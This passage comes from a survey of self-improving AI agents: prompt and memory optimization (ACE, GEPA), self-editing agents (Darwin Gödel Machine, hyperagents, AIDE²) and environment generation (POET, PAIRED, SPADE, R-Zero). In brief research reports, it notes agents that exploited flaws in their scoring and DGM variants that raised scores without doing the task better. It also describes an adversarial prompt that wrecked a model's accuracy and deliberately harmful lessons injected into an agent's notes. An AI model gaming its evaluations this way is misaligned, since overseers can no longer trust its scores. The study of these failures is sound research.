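That is a single case, but Zhang and colleagues also directly tested the effect of rewriting. Their method, ACE, stores notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One model call extracts lessons from an attempt, and another turns them into a few new or changed items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates, leaving the rest unchanged. On AppWorld's standard test, the agent completed 76.2% of tasks with ACE and 67.3% with a version that lacked the itemized updates.

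Zhang and colleagues also compared ACE with GEPA, using DeepSeek-V3.1. Averaged over AppWorld's standard and harder tests, the score was 42.4 with the original prompt, 46.4 with GEPA and 59.4 with ACE. On a medical diagnosis test, GEPA raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.4% and ACE raised it to 90.2%. A long list of specific details helps with these tasks. The two methods scored nearly the same on writing database queries (52.2% and 52.9%), and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that short, general instructions often work better for tasks like HotpotQA.

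Because the agent reads the longer notes on every task, ACE used about twice as many input tokens per task as GEPA on AppWorld, although providers charge much less for text they have already processed and stored. ACE needed fewer input tokens to produce its notes (39 million) than GEPA needed to produce its instructions (204 million), mainly because GEPA scores every promising candidate on the validation tasks.

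ACE also depends on good feedback. On AppWorld, it did nearly as well without an answer key as with one, because the agent could see whether its code ran. When it labeled terms in financial reports with no such signal, updating its notes as it went, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Occasional bad notes did less damage. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the labeling task with answers available and had a model write deliberately harmful lessons at every fifth step, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1%. With harmful lessons at every step, it fell to 66.7%.

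### Can a frozen model gain an ability it lacks?

None of these methods changes the weights, so they might only bring out what the model can already do. Some of the evidence fits this view. Reflexion didn't improve StarChat-beta's performance, and in *HALLMARK* (2026), GEPA made Claude Haiku 4.5 better at checking citations, but it still did worse than frontier models that used the default prompt. Some gains may not reflect greater ability. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.2% to 90.8% with a prompt that told it to output only the final answer in a box. The model probably didn't get better at mathematics and may just have stopped adding text that interfered with its answers.

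Theory doesn't settle the question. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) studies prompts made of trained numbers instead of words. It proves that for a given one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models), there are small sets of examples that it can't reproduce with any prompt, however long. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The results are compatible because the second proof shows only that such a transformer exists, not that any particular trained model is one. It also doesn't show that a method like GEPA would find the right prompt.

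A more practical reply is that many failures come from missing facts or procedures, and a prompt can supply both. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new type of AMD chip and measured how much of the chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic the programs used. With up to ten rounds of revision, GPT-4o averaged 4.25%. With access to technical manuals as well, it reached 16.33%. GEPA used the compiler's error messages to find relevant passages in the manuals and added information from them to the prompt. With one such prompt, GPT-4o averaged 26.85% with no change to its weights and no further access to the manuals. GEPA had developed the prompt using the same programs that were in the test, so it's unclear how well it would work for others.

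So the objection holds for the model but not for the agent as a whole, which includes the prompt and the memory. The gain still depends on how well the model applies what it reads. (The vSFT experiments test what happens when the same advice goes into the weights.)

Models also don't always follow their own notes. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) examines agents that store both raw records of past attempts and short lessons drawn from them. The agents often ignored or misused the lessons, even when their performance improved. A higher score after an agent starts keeping notes is therefore weak evidence that it follows the notes.

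Prompts can also affect a model in ways that have little to do with their instructions. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find prompts that made GPT-5 mini worse at AIME-2025 without contradicting the task. The most effective one added a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the normal instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. Someone reading that prompt would have had no reason to expect this. So although notes and prompts are much easier to read than weights, finding out what they do still takes experiments.

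## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own program

GEPA and ACE improve the text that a frozen model reads. The scaffold also contains program code, and a coding agent is built to edit code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave a coding agent its own program to edit. (Jenny Zhang led this work. The Zhang behind ACE is someone else.)

The name refers to the Gödel machine, which may rewrite itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice. If an agent gives itself a new tool for running tests, for example, whether the tool helps or confuses it depends on the model's training and the tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore tests each change on a set of coding tasks.

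Trial-and-error search can get stuck when no single edit improves the best version so far. To avoid this, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions from which the search can branch off again. The "Darwin" in its name refers to this archive.

### One cycle of self-modification

The first agent in the archive is deliberately simple. It consists of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one that runs commands and one that can only display or overwrite whole files. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. Each cycle has five steps:

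1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt another 140.
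5. The program archives every child that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

One early change let the agent's file tool view a few lines or replace one passage instead of handling the whole file. Another made the agent check its work and try again if it had changed nothing or only the tests. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

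The model o1, not the agent itself, diagnoses the agent's failures, using a prompt that never changes. The prompt includes the hidden tests for the failed task, so o1 could have suggested building the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs or the modified code. However, some variants the DGM produced scored higher without doing the task any better.

### Why weaker agents stay in the archive

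To choose a parent, the program gives each agent i a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Here α_i is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n_i is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor rises with the score, most steeply around 50%. The second falls with every working child, so the search shifts toward agents it has explored less. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents.

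Suppose the archive holds three agents. The best one solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children, a newer one solves 30% and has none, and the original solves 20% and has three. Their weights are 0.100, 0.119 and 0.012, so their chances of being chosen are about 43%, 52% and 5%. The newer agent is the most likely choice, although it solves far fewer tasks than the best one. Every agent in the archive that hasn't reached a perfect score has some chance, including the original.

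A change that lowers the score can make a later change possible. In the SWE-bench run, the ancestors of the best agent include two, from the 4th and 56th cycles, that scored lower than their parents. A program that kept only improvements would have discarded them. GEPA's selection rule preserves variety for a similar reason, but it keeps building on a prompt only if that prompt is the best on some task, whereas the DGM's archive can include agents that aren't the best at anything.

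### What self-editing and the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on SWE-bench and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On Polyglot, the smaller model o3-mini attempted the tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did the self-editing. The table shows the best agent from each version of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
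| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These results are from 2025, and frontier coding agents now score far higher. At the time, the best open, human-designed agent for the same model scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The DGM roughly matched that score after starting from a much simpler agent, though some closed agents already scored higher.

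The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the agent barely improved, because one bad edit handicaps every later version. Self-editing also mattered, but its contribution is harder to measure. The full DGM cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, and the version in which the starting agent made every change cost about $10,000, so the 11-point gap partly reflects the difference in budget. The gap also rests on a single run of the full system. The Polyglot result is more reliable because it comes from three runs, which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

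The best agent's score is also somewhat inflated, since the program picked that agent for doing well on those same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a smaller gain than on the 50 tasks.

Part of the improvement may come from extra computation at run time. The better agents generally cost more to run than the starting agent, as expected of agents that attempt a task several times. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) cites an evaluation in which automatic changes to the scaffold sometimes failed to beat simpler ways of using more computation on each task, and could badly overfit the tasks used to select them. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their best agent with a starting agent given the same budget per task.

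The overfitting worry is easier to check, by moving the finished agent to new conditions. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one that evolved there. In the other direction the gain was small, from 20.0% to 24.5%. Changing the model gave equally uneven results:

| Agent evolved on | Model after the change | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
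| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked well with a scaffold that had evolved around an older model, though it did no better than that model when neither had the scaffold. A change to the older model's weights could not have carried over in this way. Zhang and colleagues also count the Polyglot results as evidence that the improvements carry over, but there the scaffold that evolved for o3-mini helped each Claude model solve only about three more exercises. It may have corrected weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have.

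A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Most of the expense came from testing, since testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. The same number of Polyglot exercises cost about $5.

### Whether a better coder is a better improver

The DGM is recursive by design, because the agent that step 3 produces may later carry out step 3 itself. This helps only if an agent that is better at fixing bugs is also better at modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should be, since both are coding tasks.

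The paper's most direct evidence is the share of children that could still edit code. In the full DGM, 41 of the 80 children could, compared with 26 of 80 when the starting agent made every change. The version without an archive also produced only 26 such children, although its agents modified themselves. Self-editing seems to help only when the system can go back to the agents that are good at it.

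An agent's benchmark score is also an unreliable guide to how much its descendants will improve. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) reports this mismatch and describes a system that rates each agent by its descendants' scores, then uses that rating to decide which branches to extend. This system did better than the DGM on both SWE-bench and Polyglot.

Outside programming, the two skills aren't linked. An agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't become better at editing Python. In step 2, o1 is also prompted for improvements to coding ability, which would be the wrong goal for a poetry agent.

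### Hyperagents: an editable improver

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this dependence on coding by making the improver editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a "meta agent" that modifies the program, including the meta agent itself. The meta agent is the improver, and it decides what to change, replacing the fixed diagnosis by o1.

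It starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier versions' test results and the number of cycles left. The archive works as in the DGM, with a slightly different formula for choosing parents.

On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the original DGM, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The two more important tests were outside coding. In one, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot during reinforcement learning. The agents practiced on rewards for walking, then had to write one that made the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The table gives medians over five runs of 100 cycles.

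| Version | Paper decisions, accuracy | Robot reward, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0% | 0.000 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the improver fixed | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 63% | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the gain, because the starting agent scored nothing due to answers in the wrong format. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so about half is a fairer baseline for the 71% than zero. The score also measures agreement with past decisions, which are subjective, and doesn't show that the agent writes good reviews.

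In the robot test, the obvious formula, which rewards height directly, teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can. Hyperagents almost always found rewards that made it jump instead. Their lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task, but they performed that well without anyone rewriting the instructions.

### Testing a learned improver in a new domain

A rising task score doesn't show that the improver has improved, because even a poor improver can find good changes if it makes enough attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the improver separately. They gave hyperagents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks the new task of grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems on a four-level scale. The improver could change the task agent but not itself. Its score was the gain in grading accuracy from the starting task agent to the best one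 it produced in 50 cycles.

Because a hyperagent has two parts, they could also transfer each part alone:

| Part taken from the earlier runs | Median gain | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

This is the clearest evidence among these systems that an improver can improve. The evolved improver was much better than the original at a task that neither had seen. A better task agent can't explain the gain, since the task agent in the third row was the original. When Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with agents from the hand-adapted DGM, the median gain was zero.

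The improvers' evolved code recorded each version's scores, looked for trends, and kept notes on what had worked. One note described version 55 as the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and version 64 as better balanced. Two versions later, the agent was accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy had dropped to 52%. The improver attributed this to an overcorrection and wrote explicit criteria for rejection. Other code raised a warning whenever one answer dominated. Nobody had asked for these features. The notes resemble those that Reflexion and ReasoningBank keep, except that they are about how to modify the agent.

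However, the size of the gain depends heavily on the weak starting point. The original task agent again scored zero because of its output format, and the original improver had only its one-line instruction. An improver that had only learned to look at the test results before editing would have a large advantage. This can't be the whole explanation, since the evolved improvers ended up close to a grader designed by people, which scored 0.67. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from such basic improvements.

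The advantage also shrank when the original had more time to improve. In runs of 200 cycles in which the improver could change too, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61 and those that started from the evolved versions reached 0.64, not a significant difference. The earlier learning sped up progress more than it raised the final score. A search that started from the human-designed grader and an evolved improver raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

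Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the process speeds itself up. In their experiments, improvement leveled off within a few hundred cycles. They also counted cycles rather than computation, even though evolved agents could make more model calls in each cycle. A run of 100 cycles on the paper and robot tasks used roughly 84 million tokens, about 40% of them for self-modification and the rest for testing.

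The hyperagents could not edit the tests, the underlying model or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. In a side experiment, they started with random selection and could rewrite it. In every run, they came up with variants of a well-known formula that adds a bonus for less explored options. Their average score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random selection and 0.53 for the handmade rule, but the differences were not significant.

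Zhou tried a more restricted version of the same idea, in which one frozen model plays text-based games, rewrites its scaffold, and rewrites the strategy for rewriting the scaffold. The code that rewrites the strategy is fixed. Scores rose by 39.3 points on BabyAI, a set of simple instruction-following tasks, and by 33.0 points on the survival game Crafter. Scores did not improve on NetHack, a very hard dungeon game. Zhou attributes this to the limits of the frozen model and to a lack of useful feedback, since the results don't show which changes helped if every version fails in much the same way.

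### AIDE²: an improved agent in the improver's place

On July 14, 2026, the company Weco published results from AIDE², a system that applies this kind of search to a research agent. *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, a profile of Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, describes the company's earlier agent, AIDE, which does machine-learning engineering by writing programs, running them and building on the most promising ones. AIDE² adds an outer loop, in which an outer agent rewrites the inner research agent's code, runs the new version on a set of problems with a fixed budget, and keeps it if the results improve.

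According to a technology blog post, Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the system ran for eight days without human help. It went through 100 steps, rejected about 90% of the changes, and produced seven successively better versions. The last version beat a research agent that Weco's experts had tuned by hand for two years. It also did better on tasks not used in the search, so the outer agent probably had not just fitted the code to the test problems.

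The outer loop scored each version on a measure hidden from the inner agent. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the rate at which the inner agent exploited flaws in its scoring fell from 63% to 34%. Exploiting those flaws presumably didn't improve a version's score on the hidden measure, so versions that relied on it had no advantage in the selection.

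Weco presented the results as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. AI Agent Store (2026), a news digest from a week later, calls this a claim and notes that the code and reproduction materials were still to come. The results do show that an AI system working unattended can improve a research agent beyond what experts had achieved. But the outer agent stayed the same during those eight days, so this part of the experiment resembles the version of the DGM in which the starting agent makes every change.

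Self-improvement is recursive only if the improved research agent is also better at improving research agents. This is a reasonable hope, since rewriting an agent to raise its score is itself a kind of machine-learning engineering. The swap described earlier, in which a discovered agent took over the outer loop, tested this directly and found no clear difference between the old and new improvers in three runs each. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese explainer, concludes that AIDE² produced lasting improvements but has not been shown to be better at producing the next one.

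AIDE² and the hyperagents may have produced different results because their improvers started at different levels. The hyperagents' improver began with a one-line instruction and no procedure for checking results, so it was easy to improve. AIDE²'s outer agent was presumably competent from the start, and a few versions' worth of progress on machine-learning problems might add little to its skill at rewriting code. A difference too small to detect in three runs could still matter if it accumulated over many generations, but nobody has yet run AIDE² for enough generations to test this.

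## POET: environments that change along with the agents in them

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² improved by working on tasks that people had selected in advance. An agent that can already solve most of a fixed set of tasks has little left to learn from them. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) described a system that creates new training environments while it trains agents to handle them. POET introduced this approach to deep learning, and recent work on language agents still builds on it.

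POET's most direct predecessor was minimal criterion coevolution, a 2017 method in which mazes and maze-solving networks evolve together. That method kept a new maze only if an existing network could solve it. POET also keeps environments that no agent can solve yet, as long as an agent does well enough in them to suggest that it could learn to solve them.

### How POET creates and selects terrains

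POET's agents are neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker. Each has about 2,800 weights, judging by the layer sizes. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses some for tilting and for motor effort, and loses 100 if it falls. Each environment is an obstacle course described by a short list of numbers: the heights of the stumps, the widths of the gaps, the height and number of stair steps, and the roughness of the ground.

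POET starts with flat ground and one untrained network, and then repeats three operations:

1. It creates new terrains. Any terrain whose agent scores at least 200 can be a parent. POET makes up to 512 altered copies of the parents, for example with slightly taller stumps, and gives each copy a duplicate of its parent's agent. It rejects a copy unless the agent scores between 50 and 300 on it.
2. It trains each agent on its own terrain. The training method, evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly altered versions of the agent's weights and moves the weights toward the versions that score best.
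3. It tries to transfer agents. At regular intervals, POET tests the agents from all the other terrains on each terrain, both as they are and after one training step there. If the best of them beats the terrain's current agent, it takes over.

POET prioritizes new terrains that differ most from those it has already used. In the largest experiments, it kept 20 terrains active and removed the oldest ones, along with their agents, to make room for new ones.

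A terrain counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. The lower limit of 50 excludes terrains where the agent makes little progress. The upper limit of 300 excludes terrains that are nearly as easy as flat ground, where even a walker with a poor, crouching gait scored 309. The limits are fixed, but they admit harder terrains as the agents improve. A terrain on which every agent scores 20 now might be admitted after more training.

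### Terrains that other training methods could not solve

Wang and colleagues first trained new agents directly on five terrains that POET had created and solved. They used the same training method, with five runs of up to 16,000 steps per terrain. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. Most agents learned to walk to the first serious obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling. One lowered a foot into a wide gap and balanced there until time ran out.

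A stronger comparison used a hand-made sequence of terrains, starting with flat ground and raising the obstacle settings in small random steps toward a terrain that POET had solved. The agent moved to the next terrain when it scored 200. Wang and colleagues sorted the target terrains by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 units wide (2 times the value in the standard version of the task), and roughness of at least 4.5 (4.5 times the standard value). Agents trained on the sequence often reached targets that met one condition, but fell well short of those that met two or three. POET solved terrains of all three levels in each of its three runs, which took about ten days each on 256 processor cores.

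These comparisons favor POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose the targets from terrains that POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. They also gave the hand-made sequence only as many training steps as POET had used on the target and its direct ancestors. POET used much more computation in total, because it also trained agents on other terrains that might have supplied useful skills. The results show that a simple path of rising difficulty can fail where a branching search succeeds, but a person who knew the task well might have designed a better path.

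### What the transfers contributed

In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to move forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a version of this terrain with small stumps and started a copy of the agent there. The copy kept stumbling, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred it back to the flat terrain, where it eventually scored 349. With the same amount of training, the original agent reached only 309 and never stood up, because on flat ground small changes to a working crouch don't produce a better way of walking.

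Each run made about 19,000 attempts to replace an agent, and about half succeeded. That figure overstates the value of transfers, because even a tiny improvement counts as a success. Wang and colleagues ran a better test by turning transfers off in three further runs, none of which solved a terrain that met all three difficulty conditions. The search needed transfers between its branches to solve such terrains, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine needed to be able to return to older agents in its archive.

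POET can't continue indefinitely in this world because the obstacles have maximum sizes and the walker's body never changes. According to a follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimization.

### Selecting environments by regret

POET selects terrains whose difficulty falls within limits that suit this particular walker. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) criticized it for generating and testing many environments and then discarding most of them by a hand-set threshold. They proposed training a network to design environments, which requires a measure of how good each environment is for learning.

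The obvious measure is pure difficulty, which rewards the designer when the agent scores badly. But the agent scores worst when the task is impossible, so the designer learns to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues instead used regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score. Suppose that an agent can score between 0 and 1 in a maze:

| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Difficulty (1 − agent's score) | Regret |
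|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and open | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Long but solvable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rewarding the designer for regret instead of difficulty leads it to choose long but solvable mazes over impossible ones. Regret is also zero for a maze the agent has mastered, so the designer has to find new mazes as the agent improves.

The best achievable score is usually unknown. The method of Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, called the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the agent in training:

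$$\text{regret} \approx \max(\text{antagonist's scores}) - \text{mean}(\text{agent's scores})$$

The designer and the antagonist train to increase this number, and the agent trains to reduce it. If faster solutions get higher rewards, the designer also has an incentive to start with easy tasks. For example, if the agent fails at two mazes and the antagonist gets a reward of 0.9 on the easier one and 0.6 on the harder one, the easier maze has the higher regret. But the estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If neither agent can solve a maze, its estimated regret is zero even if a solution exists.

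Dennis and colleagues trained agents on mazes from three kinds of designer and then tested them on mazes that people had designed. All the agents did well on simple layouts. On the two hardest layouts, the success rates were:

| Source of training mazes | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement of walls | 0% | 0% |
| Designer rewarded for difficulty | 10% | 0% |
| Designer rewarded for regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

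PAIRED was also the only method whose solvable mazes kept getting longer during training. In another experiment, a designer could push on the joints of a hopping robot. When Dennis and colleagues removed the limits on how hard designers could push, one rewarded for difficulty drove the robot's score to zero, while PAIRED's designer left the task possible.

They also tested a population of designers rewarded for difficulty, which was their closest approximation to POET. Its agents did not learn to solve longer mazes than agents trained on random ones. This result is weak evidence about POET itself, because POET's lower limit of 50 excludes impossible terrains and the approximation had no such limit.

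### SPADE: environments written as programs

A language model can write an entire environment as a program, whereas a maze designer can only place walls. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write such programs and to solve the tasks in them. (Bo Liu, who led this work, is not the Liu of the survey cited earlier.) Each program defines the starting situation, the effect of every action and the reward, so a task can be a single question or take many steps.

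In the tool-use version, the designer writes a set of simulated software tools, a database that the tools modify, and three to five user requests. The requests arrive one at a time, each with a check on the state of the database. The agent earns a reward only if it completes every request.

SPADE estimates regret without a second agent. The designer also writes a hint, such as a plan of which records to look up and change, but the hint must not contain the exact answer. The agent attempts the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the regret is the average score with the hint minus the average without it. In a task about an audio signal, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35. An impossible task has no regret because the agent fails it even with a hint.

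The designer's reward gives regret a weight of 0.4 and difficulty a weight of 0.6. The difficulty score is highest when the agent succeeds in 40% to 60% of its attempts. In this range, a group of attempts provides the most information for GRPO, the algorithm that trains both roles. The designer also receives passages from a large collection of documents, along with earlier environments that had high regret, to keep the tasks varied.

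Liu and colleagues tested the tool-use version on three benchmarks that it had not trained on. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Before SPADE | After SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (function calls over several turns) | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 49.0 | 52.6 |
| ACEBench-Agent (multi-step tool use) | 62.0 | 75.9 |

The gain was largest on ACEBench-Agent, whose tasks most resemble the generated ones. Liu and colleagues didn't train the same model on a fixed set of tool-use tasks, so these figures don't show that the changing environments caused the gains.

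They did make that comparison in a second version, in which the designer writes games and puzzles. The model's average on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning rose from 50.2 to 58.3. It reached 53.0 with a fixed set of environments built by people, and the same with a fixed set written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model. Without the documents, the average was 53.5, and at one point the designer wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

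It is less certain that regret itself caused the gains. On two smaller models, the estimated regret was below zero for long stretches, meaning the hints were making the agent worse, yet those models still gained more than five points each. On the largest model, a reward based on how far the agent's score departed from its recent average gave 55.9. The version with regret did better, but most of the gain didn't depend on regret.

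### Whether new tasks should come from the agent's failures

Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, challenge the idea that a generator should follow the agent closely. Their agents work on a computer through typed commands. The generator, Claude Opus 5, never sees the agent that will train on its tasks. It takes an existing task and makes it longer, puts it in a less common situation or requires a less common skill, then repeats the process on the result for 15 generations. Only the schedule depends on the agent, which moves on to the next task when it succeeds in at least seven of eight attempts.

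Fan and colleagues compared this with a method that analyzes the agent's failures and writes new tasks around them every 50 training steps. Both methods used Claude Opus 5 and the same number of environments. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the best scores over 200 steps were:

| Model | Tasks based on the agent's failures | Tasks made harder without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.9% | 71.5% |
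| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 55.1% | 64.9% |

They argue that an agent's failures reveal only weaknesses that show up in the starting tasks, and that failures become rare as training succeeds. But their implementation of the competing method is only one version of it, and it produced new tasks only a few times per run.

This need not conflict with SPADE's advantage over GPT-5.5's fixed set, because Fan and colleagues' tasks form a long series of increasing difficulty, and the agent's results determine how fast it advances. Both experiments are consistent with the view that an agent needs tasks of suitable difficulty at each stage, whether or not they were designed around its failures. By the definition used here, Fan and colleagues' system is a borderline case of environment-driven change, because the agent's results affect which tasks it gets but not what the generator creates.

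### Checking that a generated task is valid

POET's simulator measures how far the walker gets, so a new terrain can't come with an incorrect test of success. For generated software tasks, a language model writes both the task and the verifier, the program that decides whether the agent succeeded, so the verifier can be wrong.

For every task, Fan and colleagues check that a reference solution passes the verifier and an empty solution fails, and they have a language model review the task's quality. SPADE runs each program to confirm that it works. For tool-use tasks, it also tests every success condition from several starting states and has a language model confirm that some tool can meet each condition.

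*LegoEnv* (2026) has stricter conditions, which test each part of the verifier separately. Suppose a task requires the invoice agent to enter a due date and leave the customer's address unchanged. The check on the date must fail at the start, pass after the reference solution, and fail again if someone removes a step from that solution, such as entering the date. The check on the address must pass both before and after, but some possible change must make it fail. Finally, a reset must restore the original state so that every attempt starts the same way.

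A verifier can meet all these conditions and still reject a correct solution that differs from the reference. In *VerifierBench* (2026), verifiers written by language models rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. They sometimes imposed requirements that were not part of the task. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a better result for one system, whose verifiers agreed with human judges on 84% of 400 attempts.

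These errors also distort the choice of tasks. If an agent solves a task every time but the verifier accepts only half its solutions, the task appears to have medium difficulty. A program that selects for medium difficulty will keep it, and training will then reward whatever the verifier happens to accept. Selecting tasks by regret doesn't fully prevent this, since a hint could help just by revealing the form of answer the verifier accepts. The same problem makes results on very hard tasks difficult to interpret. In Fan and colleagues' later generations, the success rates of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to zero. The reference solutions show that the tasks are possible, but the success rates would also be zero if the verifier accepted little besides those solutions.

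For most of its tasks, *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the conditions of an existing task and keeps the human-written verifier instead of writing a new one. In a household simulation, for example, it can hide a mug in a drawer before the agent starts. For a coding agent that submits repairs without testing them, it can block submission until the agent has run the tests. The system then has the agent attempt the changed task and rejects the change if the task has become impossible or too easy.

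### Where the improvement is stored

POET's improvements are stored in the weights of its walkers, so the trained networks would walk just as well without the terrain generator. POET is therefore parameter-level as well as environment-driven. SPADE is too, and because its designer and agent share one set of weights, training also improves the designer, which is part of the improver. The rest of the improver, including GRPO, stays fixed.

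EnvHarness shows that a changing environment can also lead to task-level improvement. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues kept the model frozen and used ReasoningBank to turn its attempts into written lessons. On ALFWorld, the household simulation, the success rate was 68.3% with lessons from the changed tasks and 62.4% with lessons from the original tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 52.6% and 49.9%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

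They then trained the weights of another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with GRPO in changed environments. Its success rate on ALFWorld was 88.4%, compared with 85.5% after training in the original environments.

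## R-Zero: a language model that sets its own problems

SPADE's environments are programs, so code decides whether the agent succeeded. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without such a check. Their system starts with two copies of one base model, which is a language model that hasn't yet had the usual training to follow instructions. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the Solver, answers them. There is no answer key, so the program treats the Solver's most common answer to a problem as the correct one. (Chengsong Huang led this work as well as EnvHarness.)

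### How the two copies train

The Challenger works from a fixed prompt that asks for a new competition problem, hard enough that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve it. Each round has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes problems and the Solver answers each one ten times. The program calculates p, the share of answers that match the most common one.
2. The program trains the Challenger with GRPO for five steps, rewarding problems for which p is close to one half.
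3. The Challenger writes 8,000 more problems, and the Solver again answers each one ten times. The program keeps a problem if between three and seven answers match the most common one, and stores that answer as the label.
4. The program trains the Solver on these problems with GRPO for 15 steps. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The Challenger's reward for a problem is

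$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

If five of the ten answers agree, p is 0.5 and the reward is 1. If nine agree, p is 0.9 and the reward is 0.2. The program then subtracts a repetition penalty equal to the share of the batch with similar wording.

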